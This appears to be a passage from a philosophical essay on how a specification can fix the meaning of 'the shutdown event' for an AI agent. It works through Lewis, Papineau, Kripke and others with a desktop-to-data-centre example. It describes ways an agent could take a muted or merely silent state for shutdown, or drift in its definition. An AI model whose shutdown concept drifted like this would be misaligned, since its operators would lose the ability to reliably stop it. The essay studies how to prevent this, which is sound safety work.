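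Papineau doubts that anything makes one refinement the right one. Scientists once thought that caloric was a fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and that electricity was a fluid that flowed between charged bodies. They were wrong about both, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. He suspects that the difference reflects the scientists' attitudes: those who wanted to continue an established tradition kept the old term, while those who wanted to break with it dropped the term and announced a new discovery.

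Papineau thinks this doesn't threaten scientific realism, because scientists are only deciding how to use a word. For shutdown, the same kind of decision determines whether the agent treats a running process as shut down. If the evidence can't settle that decision, a better predictive model won't either, which is a strong reason not to leave it to a self-updating definition.

### Is a similar meaning enough?

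The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ned Block and Paul Churchland among the holists who reply that similar meanings are enough. Two people who share most of their beliefs about cats mean nearly the same thing by "cat", so they can communicate. Likewise, an agent that has learned one new fact about schedulers would still mean nearly the same thing by "shutdown".

According to the encyclopedia, many beliefs aren't shared to this extent. Someone who has never visited Omaha may share hardly any of a lifelong resident's beliefs about the city. The gap between an agent and its operator could be as large if the agent knows its own processes in detail and the operator knows only the button.

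Fodor and Lepore (1999) raise a deeper objection in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. They describe similarity as a popular way to save semantics if nobody can explain what makes two meanings the same. As the encyclopedia explains their objection, the usual account of similarity depends on sameness of meaning, the notion it was meant to replace. Suppose we say that the old and new versions of an agent have similar meanings because both believe that a shutdown ends the computation. They share this belief only if "computation" means the same to both, and a holist can't assume that because the two versions differ in other beliefs.

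Block can reply by separating two kinds of meaning. A word's narrow meaning is its role in a person's reasoning, and its wide meaning concerns what it refers to. Two inferences can then count as the same if their words refer to the same things, even when their narrow meanings differ. Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two kinds of meaning and why, for instance, a word couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" but refer to the number four.

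We can answer this with a definition of Lewis's kind, because its clauses determine what the term refers to. But in doing so we accept much of Fodor and Lepore's argument. We can compare two definitions of "shutdown" only if old terms such as "button" and "computation" refer to the same things in both, so the similarity depends on some sameness of content.

### Measuring similarity between networks

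Churchland looked for similarity in the activity of neural networks. Each pattern of activity is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the network, and on his view, representations with similar meanings lie close together. In their 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore object that we can compare positions in two such spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. They say that deciding whether two dimensions have the same meaning is the original problem again.

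Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answer that we can ignore the dimensions and compare distances. Their method has three steps:

1. Present the same set of stimuli to both networks and record the activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of recorded patterns.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

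For m stimuli, each list contains m(m − 1)/2 distances. If the distances between three stimuli are 1, 2 and 3 in one network, and 2, 4 and 6 for the same pairs in another, the correlation is 1 because the arrangements differ only in scale. Rotating or shifting either space doesn't affect the result, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, to imitate species with different sense organs. Three encodings represented the light measured at twelve wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or bell-shaped patterns of activity. The fourth used only each sample's serial number, which carried some information because the samples were sorted by colour. They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random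 weights, and recorded the activity of each network's three hidden units, which lie between input and output.

Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the decimal, binary and bell-shaped encodings were all above 0.8, and they were somewhat lower when one of the networks used serial numbers. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units, and Laakso and Cottrell report that the networks still developed similar representations. A later article, *Content and cluster analysis* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2000), presents the procedure to philosophers as a way of allowing for individual differences between networks while preserving sameness, or at least similarity, of content.

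Some of this agreement was present before training. The decimal and bell-shaped inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, so the agreement between networks trained on them is unsurprising. The binary inputs are better evidence, because their correlation with the other two was only about 0.6.

The experiment shows that someone can compare two networks without first matching their dimensions. It is less clear whether this answers Fodor and Lepore, who also argued that individuals can have histories with almost nothing in common. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Churchland's defenders can't use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to meet this part of the challenge. In the colour experiment, all the networks saw the same samples and learned the same five labels. Successive versions of one agent also share much of their history, so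 the method is better suited to comparing them than to comparing an agent with its operator.

Even then, the overall score could stay high if an agent's representation of the shutdown event, the one that matters, moved to a quite different position. With 100 events, there are 4,950 pairwise distances, and only 99 of them, or 2%, involve the shutdown event. A tester would have to examine those 99 separately.

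Researchers have since extended the method and developed many alternatives. Townsend (2023) adapted it to compare networks with a wider range of settings. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the glut of competing similarity measures in the literature and asks what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Some measures, including representational similarity analysis, compare the geometry of the systems' responses, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. The encyclopedia also lists recent defenders of similarity who hold that a word's meaning depends on its distribution in a body of text, an approach usually associated with large language models.

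A good match in geometry can also be misleading. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings from representational similarity analysis could arise because researchers draw incorrect conclusions about how the systems work. For example, suppose one agent represents a shutdown as a loss of power, and another represents it as the end of computation. On a desktop computer the two always occur together, so both agents could arrange the test events identically and get a perfect similarity score. But they would disagree about whether a shutdown had occurred if a scheduler ended their processes on a rack that still had power.

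The forum post *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* connects these measures with ontology identification, which involves finding the parts of an AI system's model that correspond to things people talk about. It reports wide disagreement about how to measure representations, and only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally converge on the same ones. For now, then, a similarity score seems more useful as a reason to inspect a system than as proof that "shutdown" has kept its meaning.

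### Changing beliefs with a stable referent

Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that holists don't need to settle for similarity of meaning. He accepts that the meaning of a term depends on all of a person's beliefs, but he rejects the instability thesis, on which any change in someone's attitude toward a sentence changes the meanings of its terms.

Jackman compares meanings to course grades. A student's final letter grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but one more point on a quiz will usually leave it unchanged, and two students can earn the same grade with different marks. The function from marks to grades is therefore many-to-one. A moderate holist says the function from beliefs to meanings is also many-to-one, whereas a radical holist says that every difference in belief produces a difference in meaning. In the data-centre example,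 the function from definitions to events is many-to-one too, since several definitions pick out event a.

Jackman illustrates his view with a principle from N. L. Wilson, on which a speaker's words refer to whatever makes as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible. The beliefs can be weighted so that deeply held ones matter more. Suppose someone regularly calls salamanders lizards. If "lizard" also referred to salamanders, those remarks would be true, but the speaker's more central belief that all lizards are reptiles would be false. So "lizard" still refers only to lizards, and the remarks about salamanders are mistakes.

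On Jackman's view, an agent can be wrong about shutdowns even though all its beliefs help determine what the term refers to. If it believes that every shutdown follows a warning, and the operators then press the button without one, event a can still fit its beliefs better than any other event, in which case the belief about warnings is false. His view also offers an answer to the objection about similarity. Two people's beliefs can count as shared when they have the same truth conditions, and he thinks that a person's beliefs as a whole determine those conditions.

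The referent is stable only while one candidate has a clear lead. Jackman acknowledges that enough changes to comparatively unimportant beliefs can occasionally change what a word means. After the move to the data centre, candidate a fitted three of the four original clauses and its rivals fitted two, so the fault could produce a tie by removing just one clause. If the agent's later beliefs also count, they could break the tie in favour of candidate c.

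Pessin (*In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, 1995) concedes that holism has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe in principle, but argues that it can avoid them in practice. His argument is plausible for conversation, where people can ask what someone meant and correct a misunderstanding. It is less reassuring when an agent believes it has already shut down, because its operators may see only that it has gone quiet.

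The operators could look for such a shift by keeping the frozen definition alongside the self-updating one and comparing the results after each change of model. After the fault, the self-updating definition might pick out c while the frozen one picked out nothing, which would give them a reason to check the button.

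## Can a small core of clauses do the defining?

A frozen definition tends to last longer if it has few clauses. This suggests remedying holism by letting a small core of clauses define "the shutdown event" and treating everything else that people or the agent believe about shutdowns as ordinary belief, which can prove false without changing what the term names. If the core consists of the button and cessation clauses, an agent that moves to the data centre and finds the racks still powered after a shutdown has learned something about shutdowns without any change to the definition.

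In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis distinguishes claims that enter a definition as conjuncts, which all have to be true, from claims that belong to a cluster, most of which have to be true. He also imagines conjuncts so important that nothing could even nearly fit the definition without satisfying them perfectly. Core clauses are conjuncts of this kind. If cessation is a core clause, event c, in which the agent merely goes silent, is not a shutdown, however well it fits the other clauses.

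The designer then needs a reason to put one clause in the core and leave another out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a familiar criticism of molecularism, the view that only a few of a word's links fix its meaning. Critics say this view is an unstable position between atomism and holism, because once we let some links in, it is hard to find a compelling reason to keep the rest out.

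### Where to draw the line

Lewis defines terms using only platitudes, meaning claims that are common knowledge, because he thinks the meanings of our words are common knowledge too. Few operators know that a scheduler ends the agent's processes, so his rule excludes schedulers from the definition of "shutdown".

A follower of Quine can reply that common knowledge includes facts as well as meanings. Everyone knows that there have been black dogs, to use Quine's example, but a person can understand "dog" without knowing this. The rule would also have allowed the clause that caused trouble in the data centre, since owners of desktop computers all knew that shutting down cuts the power.

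The rule can also admit too few clauses. In *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, Raatikainen examines the research programme that grew out of Lewis's method. He doubts that a stable, shared set of platitudes generally exists. Even if a community has one collectively, most of its members, perhaps including the philosopher who compiles the list, may not know all of it. In a data centre, for example, if the console staff know about the button but only the engineers know what happens to the processes, the common knowledge may include only the button and intent clauses, which fit both a and c.

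Michael Devitt looks instead at what we use meanings for. *Coming to our Senses* (1995) argues against inferring that all of a word's inferential links fix its meaning from the premise that some do. Fodor accepts that inference, and avoids its holist conclusion only by denying that any inferential links fix meaning. He and Lepore doubt that anything suitable separates the meaning-fixing links from the others. "Maybe it's their length; or whether they are tokened on Tuesday", they write, in a passage Devitt quotes in the book's chapter *A Case for Semantic Localism*.

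In *Precis of Coming to Our Senses* (1997), Devitt argues that a group of inferential links makes up a meaning if ascribing it serves the purposes for which we ascribe beliefs. We ascribe beliefs to explain people's behaviour and to learn about the world from them. If a colleague believes it is raining, her belief explains why she is carrying an umbrella and gives us a reason to take ours.

Devitt argues that only small groups of clauses do the defining. We say that engineers and people who know nothing about machinery both believe the wheel is an important invention. Their other beliefs about wheels differ enormously, so what they have in common cannot be a large share of anyone's beliefs. Similarly, terms like "capitalist" and "price" are useful because they apply in many different economies. If being a capitalist depended on everything else in the economy, economists would need a new property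 for every moment of its history.

Operators want an instruction such as "never block a shutdown" to apply to a desktop computer, a data centre and whatever replaces them, which supports a short definition of shutdown. The power clause makes that broad application harder because it ties the term to one kind of installation.

Devitt also denies that the claims in a core have to be certain. If "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor", then "All bachelors are unmarried" reduces by definition to a logical truth. But people can be wrong about what their words mean, and he thinks even logic is open to revision in the light of experience. A core therefore doesn't need the kind of truths Quine attacked, which no experience could overturn.

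A Quinean can accept all this and still ask which few links belong in the core. Devitt's argument supports choosing a small group over a large one, but there are many small groups. A definition made from the button and cessation clauses is as short as one made from the intent and cessation clauses, and both pick out event a in the data centre. They differ in what they pick out only after the fault that stops a press from ending the processes. Appealing to purposes does not obviously settle which definition gave the meaning of "shutdown" all along.

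Other philosophers have tried to rebuild the analytic–synthetic distinction itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have grown more optimistic in recent decades, though the matter remains controversial. Paul Boghossian, for example, counts a sentence as analytic if understanding it is enough to justify believing it. By this standard, the cessation clause belongs in the core if understanding "shutdown" is enough to justify believing that a shutdown ends the computation.

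Timothy Williamson objects that competent speakers can reject almost any such sentence. He imagines a man who thinks "every vixen is a vixen" implies that vixens exist, and who rejects the sentence because a conspiracy theory has convinced him that they don't. The man is eccentric, but he understands English. A more ordinary example is the Montana bill, which used "full shutdown" for a measure that could leave the system computing, though its drafters presumably understood the word.

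### Definite and doubtful clauses

Papineau accepts that, for many claims, nothing settles whether they belong to a definition. He argues that this usually doesn't matter. His model sorts the claims that people accept about a thing into three classes:

- definite clauses, which certainly help to define the term (he writes T_y, for "yes");
- doubtful clauses, which perhaps do (T_p, for "perhaps");
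- ordinary beliefs, which certainly do not (T_n, for "no").

Lewis later made a similar division in *Naming the Colours*. Folk theories have no authoritative text, so he sees no sharp way to tell which claims are "non-negotiably" part of one, which are provisionally part of it and which are not part of it. He adds that no hidden fact settles this, and that our indecision is harmless within limits.

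Papineau's model makes those limits exact. Each way of settling the doubts gives a version of the definition, made of all the definite clauses and some selection of the doubtful ones. The shortest version has no doubtful clauses and the longest has all of them. Since adding a clause can only remove candidates, any version D lies between the two:

things that fit the longest ⊆ things that fit D ⊆ things that fit the shortest

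The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If exactly one thing fits the shortest version, and it also fits the longest, then it is the only thing that fits D. Every version therefore names the same thing, and we can use the term without choosing a version. Ten doubtful clauses give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, but a designer has to check only the shortest and the longest.

Suppose that, in the data centre before the fault, the button and cessation clauses are definitely part of the definition, the intent clause is a doubtful case, and the power clause is an ordinary belief about shutdowns. The shortest version of the definition, with only the button and cessation clauses, fits only event a, in which the scheduler ends all the agent's processes. Event a also fits the intent clause, so the longest version, which adds that clause, refers to the same event. Two engineers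 could therefore disagree about whether a shutdown has to be intentional and still be referring to the same event.

Papineau also allows the boundaries between the classes of clauses to be blurred. A term still has a definite referent if the clauses that clearly belong to its definition pick out one thing, and that thing satisfies every clause not clearly excluded. People can sort the clauses differently and still refer to the same thing, as long as it meets both conditions under each person's sorting. In this way, an agent and its operator can refer to the same shutdown event without having the same definition in mind.

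Other ways of sorting the four clauses are less fortunate:

| Definite clauses | Doubtful clauses | What the versions name |
|---|---|---|
| button, cessation | intent | a in both |
| button, cessation | intent, power | a in the two without power, nothing in the two with it |
| button | cessation | a with cessation, nothing without it (a and c fit) |
| cessation | button, power | a with button alone, b with power alone, nothing with both or neither |

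In the second row, it is unsettled whether the data centre has a shutdown event. The longest version requires a loss of power, which a press doesn't cause. In the third row, the definite clause fits both event a and event c, so it is unsettled whether the term refers to a single event. The last row is the worst, because the shutdown event is event a on one reading and the mains failure (event b) on another.

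The four clauses can be sorted in 65 ways that leave at least one in doubt. Only three of these give the term a definite referent in the data centre, and in one of the three, with power definite and cessation doubtful, the referent is b. On the desktop computer all 65 were harmless, because the only candidate satisfied every clause. The example exaggerates the danger, since a candidate can so easily satisfy some of its clauses without satisfying the others. But it shows that whether a doubt is harmless depends on the world model as well as the definition, so a designer can't establish once and for all that a doubt is harmless.

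Papineau also considers how terms apply in other possible worlds. Suppose it is doubtful whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom". Our atoms have nuclei, so the doubt is harmless. But if the term refers to whatever fits its definition in each possible world, it is unsettled whether similar particles without nuclei would count as atoms. He thinks scientists can ignore this question. A planner may not be able to, because planning involves comparing possibilities. The agent in the example avoids the difficulty by searching only once. If it searched again in every outcome, the doubt about the intent clause would matter, because the agent would have to consider outcomes where someone has rewired the button to end the processes although the operators mean it only to silence the agent.

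### Asking the operators

Papineau treats the sorting of clauses as an empirical question about how a community uses a word. He proposes asking people what they would say in three cases. His model is right about the community if they would say that the thing doesn't exist if no single thing fitted the definite clauses, that they aren't sure if no single thing fitted the definite and doubtful clauses together, and that it exists but some of their beliefs about it were wrong if no single thing fitted all those clauses and the ordinary beliefs too.

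These answers are good evidence only if people can give up a claim without changing what their words mean, as they can on a Lewis-style definition. So if people are sure they would still say there are shutdowns after learning that none of them cut the power, the natural conclusion is that the power clause was never part of the definition. Papineau allows for exceptions, such as people who say they would be changing the meaning.

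A designer could adapt this for operators by describing, for each clause, a discovery on which that clause is false and the others hold:

| Clause | What the operators imagine learning |
|---|---|
| button | Whenever they pressed the button to stop the agent, a timer had just ended its processes and cut the power. |
| power | A press ends every process, as they meant it to, but the racks have always stayed on. |
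| intent | A press ends every process and cuts the power, but the operators meant it only to silence the agent. |
| cessation | A press cuts the power in the building, as they meant it to, but the agent carries on computing in another one. |

An operator who answers "then we have never had a shutdown" treats the clause as definite. One who answers "then shutdowns aren't what I thought" treats it as an ordinary belief, and one who can't say leaves the clause doubtful. The designer should question the operators separately and ask each one what they expect the others to say. If they all give the same answer but expect disagreement, the clause doesn't meet Lewis's standard of common knowledge.

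She could also show them records of real stops and ask which ones were shutdowns. Devitt calls this sort of exercise an identification experiment, and points out that people may be good at recognising a thing without being able to say much about it reliably. Someone then has to examine the cases and find what they have in common, which can overturn some of people's verdicts, as when biologists concluded that whales are not fish. An operator who classes a silent agent as shut down might change her mind on seeing a list of its running processes.

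The test measures how operators use the word now, and they may have learned it on machines where all four clauses were true at once. It also removes one clause at a time. An operator might accept a shutdown without a press, and a shutdown that nobody intended, but not one with neither a press nor an intention behind it. Sorting the clauses into three classes can't record that answer, but Papineau's further proposal to score candidates by the clauses they satisfy could.

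### Can a designer simply decide?

When a doubtful clause turns out to matter, Papineau again thinks that no one way of refining the definition is correct. One of his examples is the straight line. People used to assume that the shortest path between two points obeys Euclid's geometry, so they never had to decide whether a "straight line" must be both the shortest path and Euclidean. Then physicists found that physical space is not Euclidean. We can now say either that space contains no straight lines or that it contains non-Euclidean ones. Nothing in the earlier use of the words favours either option, so the choice is up to the people who use them, as it was with caloric and electricity.

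Whether something exists can seem to depend on which claims define it. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if certain neural-network models of the mind are correct, beliefs do not exist, because nothing in those models has the internal causal structure that people assume beliefs have. Papineau replies that it may be unsettled whether this structure is part of the definition of "belief". If so, showing that the models are correct would not settle whether beliefs exist.

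Lewis's later work doesn't settle the question either. Raatikainen notes that Lewis came to relax his rule that a term with several realizers names nothing, and suggested instead that its reference is indeterminate or that the term is ambiguous. This describes the operators' position after a harmful doubt has appeared, but it doesn't give them a way to resolve the doubt.

A designer has an advantage over the physicists, because she has a reason to prefer one repair. Suppose the clause about power is doubtful and the racks stay on. She can add the clause to the core, which leaves the data centre without a shutdown event, or exclude it, which makes event a the shutdown event. She wants the agent to let the scheduler end its processes, so she excludes the clause, even though the history of the word doesn't settle whether it belongs in the core.

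Even Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, accepts that a newly invented abbreviation means the same as the phrase it abbreviates, because someone created it for that purpose. But in a later essay, *Carnap and Logical Truth*, he argues that truth by convention belongs only to the act of adopting a sentence. Once the sentence has joined the rest of our theory, we can revise it like any other. This seems right for ordinary language, but a program keeps using the text of its specification, so a stipulated clause keeps its special status until someone edits it.

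Stipulation still has limits. The designer has to choose the defining clauses before she knows which doubts will matter. If she had written a precise definition for the desktop computer, she might well have included the power clause, since it was true and easy to check. And if her definition differs from what the operators mean by "shutdown", they may misread the agent's reports.

She could therefore mark some clauses as doubtful and have the program search twice, once with only the definite clauses and once with all of them. If both searches find the same event, the agent uses it. Otherwise it reports the disagreement and waits. When the button and cessation clauses are definite and the other two are doubtful, both searches give the same result on the desktop computer. In the data centre, the definite clauses alone pick out a, while the full set picks out nothing. The operators could then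 decide whether to approve a and which of the doubtful clauses to question. The check fails when both searches find the same wrong event, as they do with b when the power clause is definite and the cessation clause is doubtful.

### A core that is too thin

A smaller core is more likely to fit something, but it may not distinguish shutdown from other things that play a similar role. Michael Smith described an extreme case, the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that an analysis of moral terms must capture the platitudes about them "on pain of not being an analysis of moral terms at all" (quoted in Eriksson and Francén, *Platitudes and opacity*, 2024), but his discussion of colour terms shows that capturing the platitudes may not be enough.

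A pair of colour definitions from Lewis illustrates the difficulty. Roughly, red is the surface property that typically causes experiences of red in people who look at things that have it, and an experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause in people who look at them. Both statements are true. But if "red" and "experience of red" are both new terms, Lewis's method replaces them with variables, leaving only the claim that some surface property typically causes some inner state. Green and the experience of green fit that description equally well.

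Adding more platitudes to a theory, however many, doesn't help if exchanging two of its new terms throughout still leaves its content unchanged. For example, the claim that orange lies between red and yellow is equally true if we exchange "red" and "yellow". Any list of things that fits such a theory still fits after the two corresponding items change places. Unless those items are identical, the theory has at least two realizers, and on Lewis's original rules its terms name nothing.

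Lewis was relaxed about such circles in 1972. He thought that definitions of colours by sensations, and of sensations by colours, could all be correct even if nobody could learn both sets of words from them. He asked, "so what?" In *Naming the Colours* (1997), he called his pair of definitions "almost totally useless" to anyone who needed both. An agent is in that position because it has only the specification from which to work out which event to look for.

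Suppose the operators' console has two buttons. The left one makes the scheduler end the agent's processes (event a), and the right one only stops its outputs (event c). The designer introduces four new terms together: "the shutdown button", "the shutdown event", "the mute button" and "the mute event". In her theory, pressing each button causes the corresponding event, the operators intend both events, and the agent sends nothing afterwards. The theory is true, but it would still be true if we swapped the shutdown terms with the mute terms. On Carnap's more permissive rule, the agent could therefore take the right button to be the shutdown button and treat going silent as shutting down.

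Adding the cessation clause for the shutdown event only breaks the symmetry, since muting the agent doesn't end its computation. Using an old term, such as "the left-hand button", also breaks it, because the definition then no longer depends only on how the new terms relate to one another. The running example's button clause refers to "the designated button" for this reason. If "designated" meant only "the one that causes the shutdown event", the clause would be as circular as the definitions of red.

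Before settling on a core, a designer could list other operator actions, such as muting, pausing and restarting the agent, and check whether each also fits her definition of shutdown. Restarting satisfies the cessation clause because it ends the computation before starting it again. If the console has a restart button, and the definition doesn't identify the shutdown button independently, the button and cessation clauses together fit both shutdown and restarting.

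## Can the clauses be weighted instead?

A long core may fit no event, while a short one may also fit restarting or muting the agent. A designer could instead let many clauses count toward the definition without requiring an event to satisfy any particular one.

### Lewis's cluster

In 1972, Lewis proposed defining mental terms like "pain" and "belief" by a cluster of the platitudes about them, meaning a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of the platitudes. A state fits the cluster if it fits most of the platitudes, whichever ones those are. The terms can therefore still refer to something even if a few platitudes are false.

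With four clauses, "most" means three or four, so the cluster has five disjuncts:

| Disjunct | Events that fit it in the data centre |
|---|---|
| button, power, intent and cessation | none |
| button, power and intent | none |
| button, power and cessation | none |
| button, intent and cessation | a |
| power, intent and cessation | none |

Only event a, in which the scheduler ends all the agent's processes, fits any of the five disjuncts, so "the shutdown event" refers to a. The first disjunct is redundant because anything that fits all four clauses also fits each set of three.

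The plain four-clause definition also picks out *a* if we accept near-realizers, but someone then has to judge whether *a* is near enough. A cluster definition already allows for some unmet clauses, so *a* satisfies it exactly.

The cluster also partly answers Quine's followers, who doubt that any particular claim about shutdowns is true by definition. In Lewis's view, it is true by definition that either pain doesn't exist or most of our platitudes about it are true. Likewise, it is true by definition that either there is no shutdown event or it fits most of the four clauses, though no individual clause has to be true by definition.

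A cluster is also much more durable than a conjunction. If each of 20 clauses has an independent 0.95 probability of surviving a change of world model, the probability that all of them survive is only 0.36, but the probability that fewer than eleven survive is about one in ninety million. With four clauses, the probability is 0.99 that at least three survive and 0.81 that all four do. Assuming independence makes the cluster look more durable than it is, since clauses that share words tend to fail together.

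These figures also cover only the intended event, and a more lenient definition may fit other events too. In the five-clause theory about the operator, the system and the computation, two readings of "the computation" each fit four clauses. The cluster therefore has two realizers, so its terms name nothing under Lewis's original rules.

### From a majority to a score

Papineau finds the cluster attractive but has two criticisms. The cluster gives every platitude equal weight, so a mistake about idle processors counts as much as a mistake about the button. And if "most" means more than half, the cluster sets a definite condition, although drawing the line at exactly half seems wrong.

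He proposes ranking the claims about a thing by how important they are to its definition. A thing is the term's referent if it gets a reasonably high score for the claims it satisfies, and the more important claims add more to the score. How high is "reasonably high" remains vague. Papineau gives no formula, but the simplest is a sum:

S(x) = w_B·B(x) + w_P·P(x) + w_I·I(x) + w_C·C(x)

B(x) is 1 if event x fits the button clause and 0 if it doesn't, and w_B is the weight of that clause. The other letters stand for the power, intent and cessation clauses. Lewis's cluster is the special case in which every weight is 1 and the threshold is 3.

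The table gives the scores of the three candidates, before and after the fault that stops a press from ending the agent's processes:

| Event | Score before the fault | Score after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| a: the scheduler ends all processes | w_B + w_I + w_C | w_I + w_C |
| b: the mains supply fails | w_P + w_C | w_P + w_C |
| c: the agent stops its outputs | w_B + w_I | w_B + w_I |

Before the fault, b outranks a if w_P + w_C > w_B + w_I + w_C. The weight of the cessation clause cancels out, because both events end the computation, which leaves

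w_P > w_B + w_I.

The mains failure therefore ranks higher exactly when the power clause weighs more than the button and intent clauses combined. Event a ranks above c whenever the cessation clause has positive weight.

This makes the definition fairly tolerant of badly chosen weights. If a designer drew each weight at random between 0 and 1, b would outrank a only one time in six. After the fault, however, a comes first only if the intent clause has more weight than the power clause and the cessation clause has more weight than the button clause. Random weights would meet both conditions one time in four.

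A vague threshold does no harm as long as every reasonable value for it is above the scores of b and c and no higher than the score of a. Before the fault, the range of safe thresholds is as wide as the smaller of w_C and w_B + w_I − w_P. If every weight is 1, two engineers can disagree about whether the threshold is 2.5 or 3 and still both mean event a.

Suppose the designer gives the button clause a weight of 2, the power clause 1, the intent clause 2 and the cessation clause 3, and sets the threshold at 5. Event a scores 7 before the fault and 5 after it, while b and c score 4 throughout. The term names a both times, whereas with equal weights the fault produced a three-way tie. The program could also report a's fall from 7 to 5, prompting the operators to inspect the button. But such weights are easy to find when we already know which fault will occur.

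### The counting problem

Papineau mentions in passing that counting theoretical assumptions raises well-known difficulties. One arises in the running example if the designer replaces the power clause with three more specific claims: the mains supply is off, the processors have no power, and the memory has no power. If all six claims have equal weight, event b scores 4 out of 6, because it satisfies the three power claims and the cessation clause. Event a still scores 3. A majority of six is four, so Lewis's cluster now picks out the mains failure, though nothing in the world has changed.

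Merging clauses also affects the result. Suppose the designer combines the original button and intent clauses into the single clause that a press causes the event as the operator meant it to. Three clauses then remain, and a and b each fit two of them. Since both have a majority, the cluster names nothing.

The obvious remedy is to divide a single weight among the three claims about power. If each gets a third of a point, b scores 2 again. However, someone has to decide which claims belong together. The claims about power are closely related but not equivalent, since backup batteries can keep the processors running after the mains supply fails.

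A designer who has a rival event in mind can avoid this decision by comparing totals. She adds up the weights of the claims that fit only the intended event and checks that the sum is greater than the sum for the claims that fit only the rival. Splitting a claim cannot then mislead her, because its parts count toward the same total. But she can make this check only for rivals she has thought of.

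The problem would be worse for a self-updating definition with equal weights. A data centre has many meters, so the agent would soon hold dozens of beliefs about power but might hold only a few about what its operators intend. The beliefs about power would outweigh the others, though nobody had decided that power matters most. Papineau's ranking avoids this if new beliefs start at the bottom. He expects most claims about a thing to have minimal rank and play no part in defining it.

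### Searle and Kripke on voting

Before Lewis proposed his cluster, philosophers had already discussed the idea of a loose set of descriptions as a theory of proper names. They were responding to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell's view that a name means the same as a description, such as "the teacher of Alexander the Great" for "Aristotle". But people associate different descriptions with the same name, and nothing seems to determine which one gives its meaning.

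In *Proper Names* (1958), John Searle suggested that when we use "Aristotle" to refer to someone, we presuppose that "a sufficient but so far unspecified number" of the usual descriptions are true of one person. He thought names were convenient because of this looseness, which lets people refer to the same man without first agreeing on what makes him that man. Papineau's vague threshold is close to this idea.

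In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke restated the theory as a vote, in which a name refers to the one object that has most, or a weighted majority, of the properties the speaker attributes to its bearer. He thought weighted votes more plausible than Peter Strawson's equal ones, and compared the properties to shareholders, some of whom hold more stock than others and some of whom have no vote. He added that a theory of this kind has to specify the weights, and then argued that the theory is false.

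Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that Searle never held the theory Kripke attacked, because Searle thought that ordinary uses of a name presuppose the associated descriptions rather than assert them. This may defend Searle against Kripke, but a designer who wants to use the weighted vote still needs to know which of Kripke's objections apply to a stipulated definition.

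One objection is that Aristotle could have gone into another line of work and done none of the things we know him for, which would be impossible if his name meant "whoever did most of these things". Zvolenszky defends Searle by arguing that he meant "analytic" when he wrote "necessary", and points out that he changed the word to "analytic" when he reused the passage in a later book.

Kripke notes that the objection fails if the descriptions only fix what the name refers to and do not give its meaning. For example, astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets. If they introduced "Neptune" as the name of that planet, they could still say that Neptune might have been knocked off course long ago and never disturbed anything. An agent that searches for the shutdown event once and then keeps the result also uses its definition only to fix what the term refers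 to, so the objection doesn't affect it.

Another objection is that people often know too little about someone for a vote among their beliefs to pick that person out. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary names work by voting, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has the whole specification in its program.

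Kripke's best-known objection is that the vote can pick out the wrong person. Suppose the only thing most people believe about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really wrote the proof and that Gödel obtained the manuscript. If the vote decided whom a name refers to, those people would be talking about Schmidt when they said "Gödel", and Kripke thinks they plainly would not be. In his view, names usually spread from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to an original naming, so people can refer to someone about whom they believe mostly falsehoods.

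Kripke allows that a speaker could resolve to mean by "Gödel" whoever proved the theorem, and that the name would then refer to Schmidt. A designer who stipulates a scoring rule is doing the same thing, so if the mains failure gets the highest score, her specification does refer to mains failures. Kripke's objection still shows that this referent can differ from what the operators are talking about, because they learned the word "shutdown" from one another and may have many false beliefs about what happens when the agent shuts down. If the designer turns those beliefs into weighted clauses, her definition may refer to an event that nobody meant.

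Kripke also imagines a name whose bearer satisfies none of the usual descriptions. He reports that biblical scholars believe Jonah was a real prophet, although almost everything in the story about him is legend. If a vote among the descriptions determined the reference, "Jonah" would wrongly refer to nobody. In a shutdown specification, however, a term that refers to nothing can be the safer result.

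One of Kripke's conditions applies in full to a stipulated definition. The properties in the vote must not depend on the reference they are supposed to settle. Defining "Gödel" as the man to whom people attribute the theorem would be useless if everyone used that definition, because nobody's attribution would be to anyone in particular. Relying on someone else to settle whom the name refers to, as Strawson suggested, helps only if the chain of speakers doesn't lead back to its start.

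A designer could easily violate this condition by adding a heavily weighted clause such as "the operators record the event as a shutdown." Suppose the operators record a shutdown whenever their console displays one, and the console displays whatever the agent reports. The clause then adds weight to whichever event the agent already calls a shutdown, so if the agent is mistaken, the clause could make the mistake stable.

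### Weighted formulas

Computer scientists have a formal system that resembles Papineau's score. *Naming* aside, its purpose is to reason about uncertain facts rather than to define words. As *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) recounts, Richardson and Domingos introduced Markov logic networks in 2006. A network of this kind is a list of logical formulas, each with a numerical weight. *End-to-End Relation Extraction using Markov Logic Networks* (2017) gives the probability of a possible world v as

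P(v) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(v)).

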